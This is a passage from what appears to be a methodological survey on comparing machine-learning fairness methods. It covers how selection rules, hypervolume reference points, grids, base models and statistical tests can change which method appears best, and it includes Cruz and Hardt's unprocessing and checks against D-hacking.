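Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, showed how much the selection rule can matter. They compared four fairness methods on predicting a person's profession, out of 28, from an online biography. The groups combined gender with economic status, which was based on people's home countries. INLP is the projection method, and the other three are adversarial. ADV uses a single adversary, DADV uses several diverse ones, and A-ADV is a later variant. They measured fairness by how equal true positive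 rates were across groups, on a scale where 100% is parity.

They used seven rules to pick a model for each method on validation data, then measured how far each chosen model was from 100% accuracy and 100% fairness on the test set. A smaller distance is better.

| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest distance to the ideal point | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
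| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

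Each of the four methods was best under at least one rule, so researchers proposing any one of them could have reported it as the best by choosing a rule that favored it.

The individual results partly explain this. Under the highest-fairness rule, INLP had 100% fairness and 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so the model probably labelled almost everyone a professor. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four methods had accuracies between 81.3% and 81.5%. INLP ranked first in that row only because its most accurate model happened to be about 3 points fairer than the others.

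Chance may also have contributed. In the first row, A-ADV leads DADV by 1 point, but the fairness of A-ADV's selected models had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. In the full results, the best method on the validation data differed from the best on the test set under four of the seven rules. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rule can change the winner, but not that each method is truly best for some purpose.

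Han, Baldwin and Cohn recommend comparing methods by the area under the whole curve, which avoids model selection. DADV scored 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. They conclude that DADV is slightly better than A-ADV on this dataset, but the evidence is weak because they give no standard deviations for the areas. The evidence that INLP is worse than the other three is stronger because the gap is larger.

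### Comparing accuracy at a permitted gap

The second approach fixes the largest gap a user would permit and compares the best accuracy each method achieves within it. At a limit of 0.10, A achieves an accuracy of 0.80, while no model from B meets the limit. At 0.15, B's best accuracy is five points higher than A's. The result is easy to understand, and a user with a legal or contractual limit needs no other comparison. As before, the experimenter should pick the models using validation data and report how often each method met the limit on the test set.

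Methods should be compared under the same limit on the same fairness measure. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) chose the settings with the lowest error among those that met the fairness constraints on validation data, averaged over 10 random splits. But the constraints differed between methods. The simplest method used unreliable group labels, while the robust methods used constraints meant to allow for errors in those labels. The comparison therefore shows what a user without reliable labels would get from each method, but not which method is most accurate at a given true fairness gap.

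If the limit is unknown, the paper can report results at several permitted gaps, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and say where the curves cross. The crossing point is often uncertain. Suppose B's lead over A in accuracy grows by 0.03 as the permitted gap rises from 0.05 to 0.15, a slope of 0.3. If the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.006, the crossing point has a standard error of about 0.006/0.3 = 0.02. A crossing plotted at 0.10 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, so calling the methods indistinguishable in that range is safer than naming a winner on each side of 0.10.

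### Scoring the whole curve

An area score combines all the permitted gaps in one number. The hypervolume, the area between a frontier and a reference point, can be written as

the integral of max(0, T(g) − r) over g from 0 to v,

where T(g) is the best accuracy available with a gap of at most g, r is the reference accuracy and v is the reference gap. Where no model is available, the integrand is zero. Dividing by v gives the average accuracy above r for a user whose limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v. The reference point therefore determines which users count.

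For models A and B, changing the reference point changes the winner:

| Reference accuracy | Reference gap | Area, A | Area, B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | A |
| 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0030 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.0140 | 0.0150 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7840 | 0.7225 | A |

In the first row, A's rectangle is 0.18 wide and 0.05 high, while B's is 0.05 wide and 0.10 high. Raising the reference accuracy to 0.79 removes four fifths of A's height but only two fifths of B's. With a reference gap of 0.20, the winner changes from A to B at a reference accuracy of about 0.781.

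Many experimenters set the reference point from their results. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) takes the worst value of any method on each measure and adds a margin of 0.05. For A and B alone, this rule gives the reference point in the first row, and A wins. Adding a third method, whose only model has an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.25, raises the reference gap to 0.30, and B then beats A although neither has changed. Experimenters who use a rule like this should settle the list of methods before computing any scores.

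d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, also start from the worst observed values but describe a margin of 0.5. With that margin, every model would have a rectangle of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Most of the hypervolumes they report are lower, some below 0.05, so they must have used a smaller margin or rescaled the measures. Anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need to know which.

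The size of the margin also affects how much the two ends of the curve count. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) gives a rule for straight frontiers with both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With μ evenly spaced points, every point contributes equally when the margin is 1/(μ − 1), which is a quarter of the range for five points. The fairest and the most accurate models count more than the others if the margin is larger, and less if it is smaller. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* points out that a model beyond the reference point contributes nothing. The rule for the margin is only a guide in practice, because real trade-off curves bend.

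Saini and colleagues used the reference point in the last row of the table, with an error of 1 and a gap of 1. This point is the same for every dataset and every set of methods compared. However, most of the resulting area comes from gaps and accuracies that no user would accept, and many of their hypervolumes were close to 1, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

Partial areas avoid this by leaving out unacceptable models. Han, Baldwin and Cohn illustrate one that counts only accuracies above 0.49, and others that limit the fairness or the distance to the ideal point. Limiting both accuracy and the gap amounts to choosing a reference point, so the best way to choose one is to ask what lowest accuracy and largest gap a user would accept. The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with a stricter and a looser reference point to see whether the winner changes.

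*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) goes further and gives more weight to small gaps. It tests fairness methods applied to the predictions of large language models, with up to 24 combinations of model, method and input features per dataset. Its score is

the integral of (v − g)^γ × max(0, T(g) − b) over g from 0 to v,

divided by the value for a perfect classifier. Here b is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, and γ sets the extra weight on small gaps. The curve T joins neighbouring models with straight lines. It starts at that constant classifier, with accuracy b and no gap, and continues flat to the right of the most accurate model.

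The weight is useful because this flat extension adds area for an accurate but unfair model at gaps far beyond its own, so a method can score well through accuracy alone. Suppose b = 0.70 and v = 0.30. Without the weight (γ = 0), A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.38. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.29. The cutoff v was the gap of the most accurate classifier built on language model features, for example 0.177 for demographic parity on Adult.

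The experiments selected frontiers on validation data and computed their areas on test data, which is the right order. But they then dropped the models that did badly on the test set, which produces the optimistic frontier that Feurer and colleagues describe. The scores are therefore a little too high, perhaps more so for methods with many models.

### How the grid affects the area

A method can also lose area because the experimenter tried too few fairness strengths. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) has a simple example in which larger values are better on both measures. The frontier is the straight line y = 3 − x for x from 1 to 2, and the reference point is (0.5, 0.25). Three points on the line, at x = 1, 1.6 and 2, have a hypervolume of 1.865. Other choices of points on the same line give different areas:

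| Points on the line | Hypervolume | Share of the full area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 2.125 | 100% |
| x = 1, 1.6 and 2 | 1.865 | 88% |
| x = 1 and 2 (sparse) | 1.625 | 76% |
| x = 1 and 1.6 (short) | 1.565 | 74% |

All these points are on the same frontier, so every difference in the table comes from the grid. An experimenter could easily mistake a loss of 12% or 24% for a weakness of the method.

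Joining the points with straight lines would recover the area lost to the sparse grid here, because the frontier is a straight line. For fairness methods, those lines assume that the deployer can choose between models at random. They cannot recover the area lost to the short grid, because that grid has no model at the missing end of the frontier. The lower area is then a fair result only if the method cannot reach that end.

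### Testing the difference

Each partition gives one area score per method, so the paired comparison on shared partitions works for these scores too. Suppose ten 70/30 partitions give an average difference in hypervolume of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The ordinary paired test gives t = 2.5 and p = 0.03. With the variance corrected for overlapping partitions, t falls to 1.1 and p rises to 0.30, so the experiment has not shown a difference. The test also works for the accuracy at a permitted gap, as long as every partition has a value.

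Saini and colleagues used rank-based tests. For each dataset and pair of metrics, they ranked the three weighting methods within each of 20 splits and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. If they did, they compared the methods two at a time with a paired Wilcoxon test. Rank tests work well with skewed scores, but they treat the splits as independent, so the p-values are too small.

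A statistically significant difference can still be tiny, so d'Alosio and colleagues counted a win only if the Wilcoxon test was significant and a random score from one method had at least a 0.71 probability of beating a random score from the other. This probability measures how consistently one method leads, not how large its lead in accuracy or fairness is. A paper should therefore also report the average difference.

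Comparing many methods on many metrics produces false alarms. Seven methods form 21 pairs, and with two fairness metrics and five datasets that makes 210 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten would be significant even if all the methods were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00024. With ten partitions, however, the smallest two-sided p-value a Wilcoxon test can give is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, so even a very large difference could not be significant after the correction.

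Planning fewer tests works better than correcting for hundreds. A team with a new method can compare it with the other six on one main score, combined over datasets, which takes six tests at a threshold of 0.0083. The remaining comparisons can go in a table as exploratory results.

Combining results across metrics would be a mistake, because the better method may depend on the metric. Saini and colleagues' evolved weights significantly beat both alternatives on 10 of 11 datasets for accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the fairness metric was based on each group's false negative rate. With AUROC in place of accuracy, the counts were 7 and 5, respectively. In a model of all the results, the benefit again depended on the fairness metric, but did not clearly depend on whether accuracy or AUROC was used.

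The choice of performance measure can change which fairness strengths are on the frontier. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) tested 11 strengths on models that predict how long people survive. On the FLCHAIN dataset, six strengths were on the frontier when performance was measured by how well the model ranked people by survival time, but only one was when it was measured by the error in the predicted survival probabilities. On another dataset, ROSSI, the numbers were reversed.

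### What an average over datasets can hide

A single average can make one method look better everywhere. In the d'Alosio experiment, an evolutionary search tuned the base model and altered the group labels in the training data. The base model was a random forest or one of four others, and the test covered eight combinations of dataset and group. The table compares the random forest with a support vector machine.

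| Dataset and group | Random forest | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, race | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| Adult, sex | 0.230 | 0.244 |
| Bank, age | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| German, age | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| German, sex | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| MEPS, race | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.142 |

The random forest has the higher average, but it wins four of the eight comparisons, loses three and ties one. Even within the Adult dataset, the winner depends on whether the groups are defined by race or sex. HSIC led in the pooled FFB results, but there were similar reversals in the separate results.

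The average also gives more weight to datasets with large hypervolumes. A 5% improvement on COMPAS with race adds over four times as much to the average as a 5% improvement on MEPS. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* reduces this problem by dividing each hypervolume by the largest possible area for that dataset, which is the rectangle between the reference point and an ideal point with no gap and the lowest error. Averaging ranks removes the effect of scale, but it treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1.

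Statistical models can also hide reversals. Saini and colleagues fitted a model in which typical hypervolume varied by dataset, but the effect of a weighting method was assumed to be the same on every dataset. Letting the effect vary by dataset would show how consistent it is, and would usually widen the uncertainty about the effect on a new dataset.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency on a much larger scale, running seven fairness methods and an untreated logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from 44 tabular datasets, with five splits each. Some methods, including adversarial debiasing, tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably and none was consistently best. How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute helped explain the results of all seven methods.

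This is strong evidence against any one method being best across datasets. It is weaker evidence about trade-off curves because each method had only one model per split. A method that ranked badly on some dataset might have ranked well at another fairness strength.

To generalise to new datasets, the experimenter should treat each dataset as one observation. Five datasets are too few for a sign test, which uses only the winner on each dataset. Even if the same method won on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few datasets, a table of the difference between the methods on each one is more informative than any test.

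### Fixing the rule and showing the curve

Papers from 2025 and 2026 summarize the curves in different ways. *FairContrast* (2025) uses an area between accuracy and demographic parity to study the weight on its classification loss. *FairPOT* compares its results with the models of other methods that pass the dominance filter. The table lists these and several other recent approaches.

| Source | Summary |
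| --- | --- |
| *Fairness vs Performance* | dominance |
| *FairPOT* | comparison of non-dominated models |
| Shi and colleagues | smallest gap with at least 95% of untreated accuracy |
| *FairContrast* | area for accuracy and demographic parity |
| *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* | area weighted towards small gaps |
| Saini and colleagues | hypervolume with a fixed reference point |
| d'Alosio and colleagues | hypervolume, and number of results on a shared frontier |
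| *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* | hypervolume as a share of the possible area |
| *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* | number of tested strengths on the frontier |

With so many rules to choose from, researchers could easily find one that favours their method. If four methods were equally good and seven rules gave independent results, a given method would come first under at least one rule with probability 1 − (3/4)⁷, or 87%. Real rules often agree, so the true probability is lower, but still far above the 25% for a single rule. Researchers can remove this advantage by recording the rule, fairness metric, permitted gap or reference point, list of methods and way of combining datasets before seeing any test results.

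A fixed rule still serves only some users. If the main comparison is at a gap of 0.05, a hospital that could accept 0.10 learns little from it, and the other method may be better there. With the whole curve, each reader can look at the part that applies to them. The curve also shows problems that a single score hides, such as a grid that stops early or a lead that depends on one model that did well by chance.

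A paper can both name a winner by a rule fixed in advance and plot every selected model. It can also publish each model's accuracy and fairness gap on every partition, so that readers with a different limit can redo the comparison without training any models.

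## Does the difference come from the fairness method or from something else?

Published differences between fairness methods often come from the base model or from comparing the methods at different fairness gaps. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, corrected for both in an experiment with 11,000 trained models. After the correction, no fairness method beat taking the most accurate model available and setting a separate threshold for each group. The evidence is strong for large census datasets and much weaker for images and small samples.

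### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed group thresholds for equalized odds in 2016, and many later papers used them as a baseline. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors made this baseline look worse than it is.

One error is to compare methods that use different base models. Suppose a new method builds on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, while the baseline sets thresholds on a logistic regression. The new method may have a better trade-off curve only because boosting predicts better on that dataset.

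The other error is to compare methods at unequal gaps. Preprocessing and inprocessing methods usually leave some gap, while popular software could only postprocess to exact parity. A small invented example shows how much this matters. A model scores two groups of equal size, and half of the people in each have a true label of 1. At the most accurate thresholds, group 1 has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and group 0 has rates of 70% and 20%. If no other threshold is useful, the best that postprocessing can do is:

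| Permitted equalized odds gap | Group 1 rates (true, false positive) | Group 0 rates (true, false positive) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 or more | 80%, 10% | 70%, 20% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 75%, 15% | 70%, 20% | 77.5% |
| 0 | 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% | 75.0% |

A rival method with 77% accuracy at a gap of 0.05 is half a point less accurate than postprocessing at the same gap (77.5%), but it looks two points better when compared with postprocessing at exact parity (75%).

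### Postprocessing to any chosen gap

Cruz and Hardt find the best thresholds for any permitted gap r by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Each threshold gives a group a one false positive rate Fₐ and one true positive rate Tₐ, and these points form the group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the line between them, so the points available to a group fill the convex hull of its curve. The programme picks one point from each group's hull to minimise the error rate,

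the sum over groups a of P(A = a, Y = 0) × Fₐ + P(A = a, Y = 1) × (1 − Tₐ),

while keeping the difference in F and the difference in T between every pair of groups at r or below. Solving it usually takes a few seconds.

With r = 0, all groups must share a single point inside every hull, so the group that the model predicts worst limits the others. In the example, group 1's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, while group 0's stays at 75%. Group 1 reaches its new rates only if some of its decisions are random. A small tolerance can make randomisation unnecessary, as a tolerance of 0.05 did in one case that Cruz and Hardt plotted.

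### Unprocessing, step by step

Unprocessing puts different base models on an equal footing. It solves the same linear programme without any limit on the gap, which gives each group its most accurate threshold. The full comparison works like this:

1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods, and keep their scores.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, whatever its gap.
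4. Postprocess that one model at tolerances of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to its own unconstrained gap.
5. Plot the resulting curve on test data, together with all the original models.

Unprocessing hardly changes models trained without a fairness method. Their scores tend to be calibrated within each group, meaning that in every group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a true label of 1. Cruz and Hardt prove that, with such scores, the most accurate threshold is the same for all groups, and it is 1/2 if false positives and false negatives count equally. Models produced by a fairness method change much more. They usually regain accuracy, and the gap between groups widens again.

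Suppose we compare the model in the example with a fairness-trained model B, which has an accuracy of 78.5% at a gap of 0.05. B is 3.5 points more accurate if the baseline has to reach exact parity. Allowing the baseline the same gap as B removes 2.5 of those points. If B reaches 81% after unprocessing, its scores are one point better than the baseline's 80%, which can account for the remaining point. Finally, we can postprocess B's scores back to a gap of 0.05. If accuracy is again 78.5%, setting thresholds on B's scores works as well as using B's own decisions.

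### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt combined fairness methods with four base models: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They tested these combinations mainly on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The tasks concern income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment.

| Fairness method | Kind | Base models | Pairings |
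| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | all four | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | preprocessing | all four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | preprocessing | all four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | inprocessing | all four | 4 |
| Grid search | inprocessing | all but neural networks | 3 |
| FairGBM | inprocessing | gradient boosting | 1 |

Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random configurations of each of the 20 pairings, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. The 11 scenarios were the five census tasks with four racial groups, the same five with only the two largest groups, and MEPS, a medical care survey. For the census tasks, they used 60% of the data for training and 20% each for validation and testing. They computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping the test data.

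In every scenario, the curve from postprocessing a single model matched or beat all 1,000 original models, allowing for those intervals. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. Learned fair representations reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while postprocessing added little training time.

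On three of the five tasks with four groups, the most accurate model was itself trained with a fairness method. The method was the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for moving house. A team that trains only ordinary models is therefore not following quite the same procedure.

However, this is not good evidence that fairness training improves scores. All the winners used gradient boosting, and five of the six gradient boosting pairings included a fairness method. If all six were equally good, a pairing with a fairness method would win about four tasks out of five. Cruz and Hardt also point out that some fairness methods use far more computing power, which could explain their higher accuracy.

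### How strong is the evidence?

Cruz and Hardt used validation data to choose the model to postprocess, but they plotted all the other models at their test results. This gave the competitors an advantage, because one could have risen above the curve by luck. None clearly did, which makes the result more convincing.

Ten of the 11 scenarios use the same survey, which limits their variety. With two groups, the gap before any postprocessing was already below 0.1 on four of the five tasks. It was below 0.01 on two of them, so a fairness method had almost nothing to improve there.

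Cruz and Hardt also used only one partition per dataset and bootstrapped only the test data, so their intervals leave out variation from the training data and the seed. That probably matters little for the census tasks, where even the smallest test set has about 120,000 people. It matters more for MEPS, which has 49,075 people in total and gave the widest intervals. On a dataset of that size, the experiment could fail to detect a method that is slightly better than postprocessing.

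### What theory predicts

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this result. If a score equals the true probability that a person's label is 1, given their features and group, then the features add no information about the label beyond the score. Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholding such a score, with randomisation where needed, gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds.

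They also proved a bound on the loss that results because real scores only approximate the true probabilities. For each group and true label, the real score and the ideal one may put different shares of people above a threshold, and d is the largest such difference across all groups, labels and thresholds. The error rate after postprocessing is at most 2√2 × d above the best possible, so guaranteeing a loss below one percentage point requires d to be below about 0.0035. Nobody can check this on real data, where the true probabilities are unknown, so the theorem makes the experimental result plausible but the experiment is still needed.

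*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which postprocessing fails badly. In one, half of all people have a true label of 1. Group membership A matches the label for 90% of people, and another feature X matches it for 80%, equally often in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier predicts A. It selects everyone with A = 1 and nobody with A = 0, so its output contains no information beyond the group. Postprocessing can then equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Predicting X would have given 80% with no gap in error rates.

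The problem disappears if the model outputs probabilities. In group 1, the probability is 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for people with X = 0. In group 0, it is 0.31 for people with X = 1 and 0.03 for people with X = 0. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 then select exactly the people with X = 1.

But the problem returns if the model can use only one feature, because the best single feature is A. Unprocessing doesn't reveal it either. With a separate threshold for each group, a model that uses only X also reaches 90% accuracy, since the most accurate choice is again to select all of group 1 and none of group 0. The two models tie without a fairness constraint, but at exact parity the model that uses A is 50% accurate and the model that uses X is 80% accurate.

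Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting can combine many features. A short scorecard or a heavily regularised linear model is closer to the counterexample. With models like these, postprocessing several of the most accurate ones is safer than postprocessing only the top one.

### Where group thresholds may not be the best choice

Group thresholds require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which Defrance and colleagues describe as often infeasible in practice. A user without that information should compare only methods that don't need it.

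Some postprocessing methods don't need group labels at prediction time. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) describes one that uses them only to fit the correction. On law school data, it reduced the largest difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions from 0.376 to 0.235, while two methods that need the labels at prediction time reduced it to 0.267 and 0.258. But the new method raised the squared error from 0.055 to 0.088, and the others raised it only to 0.061 and 0.062. The paper calls these trade-offs similar, although the new method added about five times as much error for a slightly smaller difference. On a second dataset, it had lower error and was fairer than both.

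Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and equalized odds, and newer results on images are more mixed. On CelebA, Sakata and Fukuchi's GFB, which adds a training stage, clearly beat thresholds on an ordinary model. Xu's *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) found that several methods on CelebA looked competitive once their scores had been turned into decisions, but the scores themselves still depended on the group. That dependence matters when a doctor or judge reads the score. Xu did not test group thresholds, so we can't tell whether they would have matched the new method on decisions.

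### Replies and extensions since 2025

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports Cruz and Hardt with a different kind of evidence. It applies inprocessing techniques to a finished model's predictions and reports that this matches the original inprocessing methods almost exactly. Combining inprocessing and postprocessing also seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with an inprocessing method until the gap fell below 0.1 or 0.05, then postprocessed them. On two tabular datasets, the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

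*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a contrary result on Adult. At almost the same error-rate gap (2.1 and 2.3 points), postprocessing had an accuracy of 80.3% and the paper's own penalty method had 83.3%. The comparison uses only one operating point per method rather than a curve. The postprocessed model's AUC was also almost six points lower, so it may have had a weaker base model. Unprocessing both models would show whether the base models differed in this way.

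Unequal base models also remain common in large benchmarks. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues set group thresholds on a logistic regression but trained a separate network for adversarial debiasing. Part of any difference between the two methods may therefore come from the base model rather than the fairness method.

Postprocessing can make a model less fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested one postprocessing method in eight evaluations, including farm lending and student performance. The demographic parity gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it started above 0.2, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Four cases is a very small sample, but the increase is plausible because thresholds fitted to a tiny measured gap may be correcting noise. The study compared postprocessing with doing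 nothing, so it doesn't show that another fairness method would have worked better.

### Five checks for an artefact

The easiest check is to compare a method with itself. The experimenter runs it under two names, with new seeds and partitions, and puts both copies through the whole comparison, including tuning and model selection. Any difference between the copies is noise. The differences can be large. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained a logistic regression for demographic parity on ten random splits of the German credit data, and the demographic parity gap averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on one split.

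More reruns show how large a lead has to be. If the hypervolume has a standard deviation of 0.004 between independent reruns, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0057. When two methods have the same average hypervolume, 95% of these differences fall within 0.011 of zero, so a lead of 0.008 in one run is not enough to show that a new method is better.

The same check can measure the effect of unequal tuning effort. One copy gets the grid and tuning budget of method A, and the other gets those of method B. If the second copy consistently performs better, B's grid and budget give it an advantage that doesn't come from the method itself.

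Another check is to rescale the fairness strength. Dividing every penalty weight by 4 before the code uses it leaves the method and its true curve unchanged, so if the score changes, it depends on the grid. In the earlier example with two penalties, this rescaling alone raises method A's hypervolume on the first grid from 0.0064 to 0.0077. A lead of that size over another method can't be attributed to the methods themselves until each has a grid suited to its own scale.

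Widening the hyperparameter grid shows whether a method's curve stops early because the grid was too narrow. The experimenter adds the same number of stronger and weaker settings for every method. If the new models extend one method's frontier and its rival's lead disappears, the lead came from the narrow grid. If the new models only reach the same fairness gaps as before or lose accuracy, the method has probably reached its limit, and the rival's lead is more credible.

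Swapping the base models separates the effect of the base model from the effect of the fairness method. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 82% with gradient boosting at a fairness gap of 0.05, and method B has 79% with logistic regression at the same gap. If B also reaches 82% with gradient boosting, the base model explains the whole difference. If A is three points more accurate with both base models, the fairness method is the more likely cause. If A is more accurate with one base model and B with the other, neither method is better in general, and the paper should report both results. Some methods, such as FairGBM, work with only one base model. For these, unprocessing is the best substitute for swapping.

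The last check compares a fairness method with random changes to the original model's predictions. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this baseline. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes it as replacing a randomly chosen share of the predictions, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10. If every replacement is the same label, replacing a share q shrinks the demographic parity gap to (1 − q) times its original size. Accuracy changes linearly with q, towards that of a classifier that gives everyone this label.

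For example, suppose a model has an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 0.20, and 70% of applicants have the more common label. Overwriting a random half of the predictions with that label gives an accuracy of 77.5% and a gap of 0.10. A fairness method that reaches the same gap with an accuracy of 76% is worse than this random overwriting.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 fairness methods and found that they failed this very easy test in 49% of cases. In 15% the trade-off was worse than the random baseline, and in 34% the method lowered accuracy and increased bias. The test's difficulty depends on the replacement label. The more common label gives the most accurate baseline, so it is the hardest to beat. The *Fairea* code repository published by maxhort includes results for always 0, always 1 and a random label. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*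 (2022) also uses the area between a method's result and the baseline to compare methods. Beating the baseline only shows that a method is better than chance, so that area can't replace a comparison with well-tuned competing methods.

None of these checks can detect biased labels, because a method may gain accuracy by reproducing the bias. In Defrance and colleagues' school data, the methods with the better trade-off when evaluated on people's guesses about pupils did worse on the pupils' actual results. On those results, smaller gaps went together with higher accuracy. The dataset has only 856 pupils and the experiment used five seeds, so the reversal may not hold elsewhere. It is still a good reason to be careful about calling a method better when the only available labels are suspect.

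### Choosing the favourable result

Black and colleagues call picking a model because it looks fair on one sample, whether deliberately or by accident, discrimination hacking, or D-hacking. They trained four kinds of model on ten random splits of Boston mortgage data, aiming for demographic parity between men and women. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Average over ten splits | On logistic regression's best split |
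| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On average, logistic regression was the least fair model by a factor of about two, but a company that reported only this split could present it as the fairest. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

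Choosing what to measure can mislead in the same way. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes people who add or drop sensitive attributes until a model looks fair, or who report only the fairness metrics it does well on. Someone comparing trade-off curves could similarly pick the grid, base model or scoring rule that makes a method look better.

A multiverse analysis reports results for all defensible settings instead of choosing one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted the method from psychology to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. They listed nine decisions in building a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, such as which features to include, which kind of model to train and where to set the threshold, and ran all 61,440 combinations. The equalized odds gap between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.19. How they stratified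 the train-test split explained 37.5% of the variance in the gap, and the interaction between stratification and the threshold explained another 31%.

Every finished model was also evaluated in 28 ways, for example on everyone, on one city only, or with all minorities merged into one group. For 94.5% of the models, the gap varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

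Most analysts would probably see less extreme results. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so its error rates could easily be 0 or 1 by chance, and the standard evaluation used the largest difference between any two groups. This may also explain why stratification mattered so much. Some of the options were also not defensible, such as dropping small groups from the test data, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage but included to show its effect.

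A multiverse for trade-off curves can be much smaller. Two base models, two grids, three selection rules and three reference points give 36 comparisons of method A with method B. Only the base models and grids require new training, because the selection rules and reference points can be applied to the same trained models. If 36 comparisons are too many, a random sample of the combinations may be enough. In the health insurance study, 1% of the combinations gave almost the same results as the full set about which decisions mattered most.

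The paper can then report how often each method won and which choices changed the winner. If A wins 34 of the 36 comparisons and both losses occur with the strictest reference point, users with strict requirements have reason to look closely at B. The fraction 34/36 is not the probability that A is better, because all the comparisons share the same data and adding more options that favour A would raise A's share of wins.
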